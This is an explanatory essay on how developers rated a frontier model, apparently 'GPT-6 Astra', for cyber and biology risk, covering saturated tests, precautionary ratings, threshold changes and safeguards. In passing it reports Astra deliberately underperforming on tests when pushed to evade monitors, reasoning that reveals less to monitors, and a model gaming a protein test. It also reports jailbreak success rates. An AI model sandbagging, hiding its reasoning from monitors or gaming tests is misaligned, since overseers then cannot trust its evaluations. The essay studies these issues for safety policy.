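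On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI replaced the provisional rating with a definite one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

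Experts also gave Astra real targets and supervised it without offering any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke through a browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that its copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

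This is strong evidence that Astra can attack hardened software without help, but weaker evidence that it can attack "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. So even the definite rating depends on how one interprets "many" and "hardened".

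### When every leading model fails the screen

A screen is *saturated* once every new leading model exceeds the screen's trigger. The developer then knows the result before running the test and must rely entirely on the detailed tier. This can happen well before models get perfect scores, as OpenAI's biology results for Astra show.

| Test for the High threshold in biology | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
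|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds the threshold on three of the four tests when refusals count as correct. OpenAI believes the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and says laboratory studies might still change the rating.

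The refusals matter most in the test of practical knowledge. It has 60 questions, so the scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. Its raw score was below the threshold, but it was right on 86% of the 44 questions it answered.

A low score also rules out less than it used to if the model can deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Astra could do this when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, though OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra does it unprompted.

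In cybersecurity, the tests became too easy within months. CVE-Bench helped decide the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and by September OpenAI had retired it as saturated, along with a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The tests of AI research may not stay useful much longer. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from OpenAI's experiments, which was still below the unpublished threshold for High. A later model could fix only nine more.

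Losing the screen for High does little harm if the developer gives every new leading model High safeguards anyway, but the developer then needs a working test for the next level, Critical. For biology, OpenAI kept one Critical test and added three new ones, which use unpublished laboratory data so that a model can't have memorised the answers. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest when predicting how well altered versions of a harmless virus assemble, with a correlation of 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High but not Critical in biology.

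That line depends mostly on expert judgement. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits choosing them was difficult. The tests are also only loosely related to the danger. One concerns viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerns a well-studied human protein.

Two older tests for Critical had turned out to be flawed. In one, a model had to find the single protein among five that would bind to a target. Some versions of the model worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one. Astra scored 0%. Picking one protein at random would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how Astra approached the task and is weak evidence of what it knows about proteins. The other test graded answers with a computer model, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned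 to reproduce that model's mistakes.

When quick tests can no longer rule a danger out, people have to do more of the assessment. Experts watched Astra's attacks for days, and outside organisations ran their own assessments. For biology, trials with real laboratory work would give the most direct evidence, but the trial of mid-2025 models was too small to settle the question even for those models.

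### Does the default burden harmless models?

It burdens their users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

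Accurate monitors can produce many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose one task in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches every malicious task but also flags one legitimate task in 1,000. It will interrupt about 100 legitimate tasks for every attack it stops.

A developer can reduce this burden by keeping the safeguards narrow, as Anthropic did when it limited its classifiers to biological weapons. It can also remove them if the model turns out to be harmless. Defaulting to the stricter class is reasonable even when the model is fairly unlikely to be dangerous, because a false alarm wastes some of a user's time, while a successful biological attack could kill thousands of people. The default is harder to defend when the stricter class means stopping development, because a mistake then does much more harm.

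### Does it excuse developers from finding out?

The biology ratings suggest that a precautionary rating can persist. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, again saying it lacked definitive evidence. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent's release, Astra's rating was still precautionary.

A developer may have little financial reason to resolve the doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost $2 million a month and a model stays on sale for a year. A study costs $5 million, takes six months and has a 50% chance of clearing the model. The expected saving is

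0.5 × 6 months × $2 million = $6 million

so the study is just worth its price. If it takes nine months, the expected saving falls to $3 million and the developer is better off not knowing. A clearance also goes out of date quickly, because it doesn't cover the next, more capable model.

The public has more to gain from the study. If it shows that a model can help novices make weapons, the finding probably applies to the model's successors too. It would also indicate how strong the safeguards need to be and how close the next threshold is. Regulators or several developers together could therefore pay for such studies, and a provisional rating could come with a deadline for the developer to publish what it has learned.

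In cybersecurity, a provisional rating doesn't have to last long. Evaluators can find out within days whether an attack on a browser works, and OpenAI reached a definite conclusion about Astra in less than four weeks.

### Can a developer escape by moving the threshold?

The default protects people only if the threshold and the duties attached to it do not change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an online article, points out that when Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the policy then in force had no public definition of ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked.

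OpenAI's 2025 framework has a different kind of escape clause. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met.

The duties can also be too vague to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online critique of that release, calls OpenAI's High security standard weak and says outsiders cannot disprove a claim to have met it.

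Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, such as the leaked answer in OpenAI's protein test. To avoid changing a threshold just to get the result it wants, a developer could judge each model by the threshold in force when testing began and apply a new one only to later models. If it wants to use a looser threshold sooner, it should publish the results under both.

### Restrict, delay, protect or study

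A developer that can't rule out a danger has four main options, and OpenAI used the first three for Astra's hacking abilities.

| Option | Example | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's advanced hacking abilities | A few identifiable people have most of the legitimate need | An attacker may take over a trusted account |
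| Delay | OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release | Better safeguards or tests are weeks away | Waiting produces no evidence by itself |
| Add safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 | An attacker would need help many times | Attackers may find a way round them |
| Commission a realistic study | Laboratory trials with novices | The same doubt will recur with later models | It is slow and may be inconclusive |

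Safeguards let most people use the model, so developers tend to prefer them. But a developer that adds them has exchanged one hard question for another, since it must now show that the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

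1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with classifiers and account bans. But some of its monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

A developer can sensibly delay the release until it has tested the safeguards, then open the riskiest abilities only to vetted users. If the next model is likely to raise the same doubt, the developer can also start a realistic study at once. This approach doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released. The developer should therefore finish the study first and keep the weights private until it can rule the danger out.
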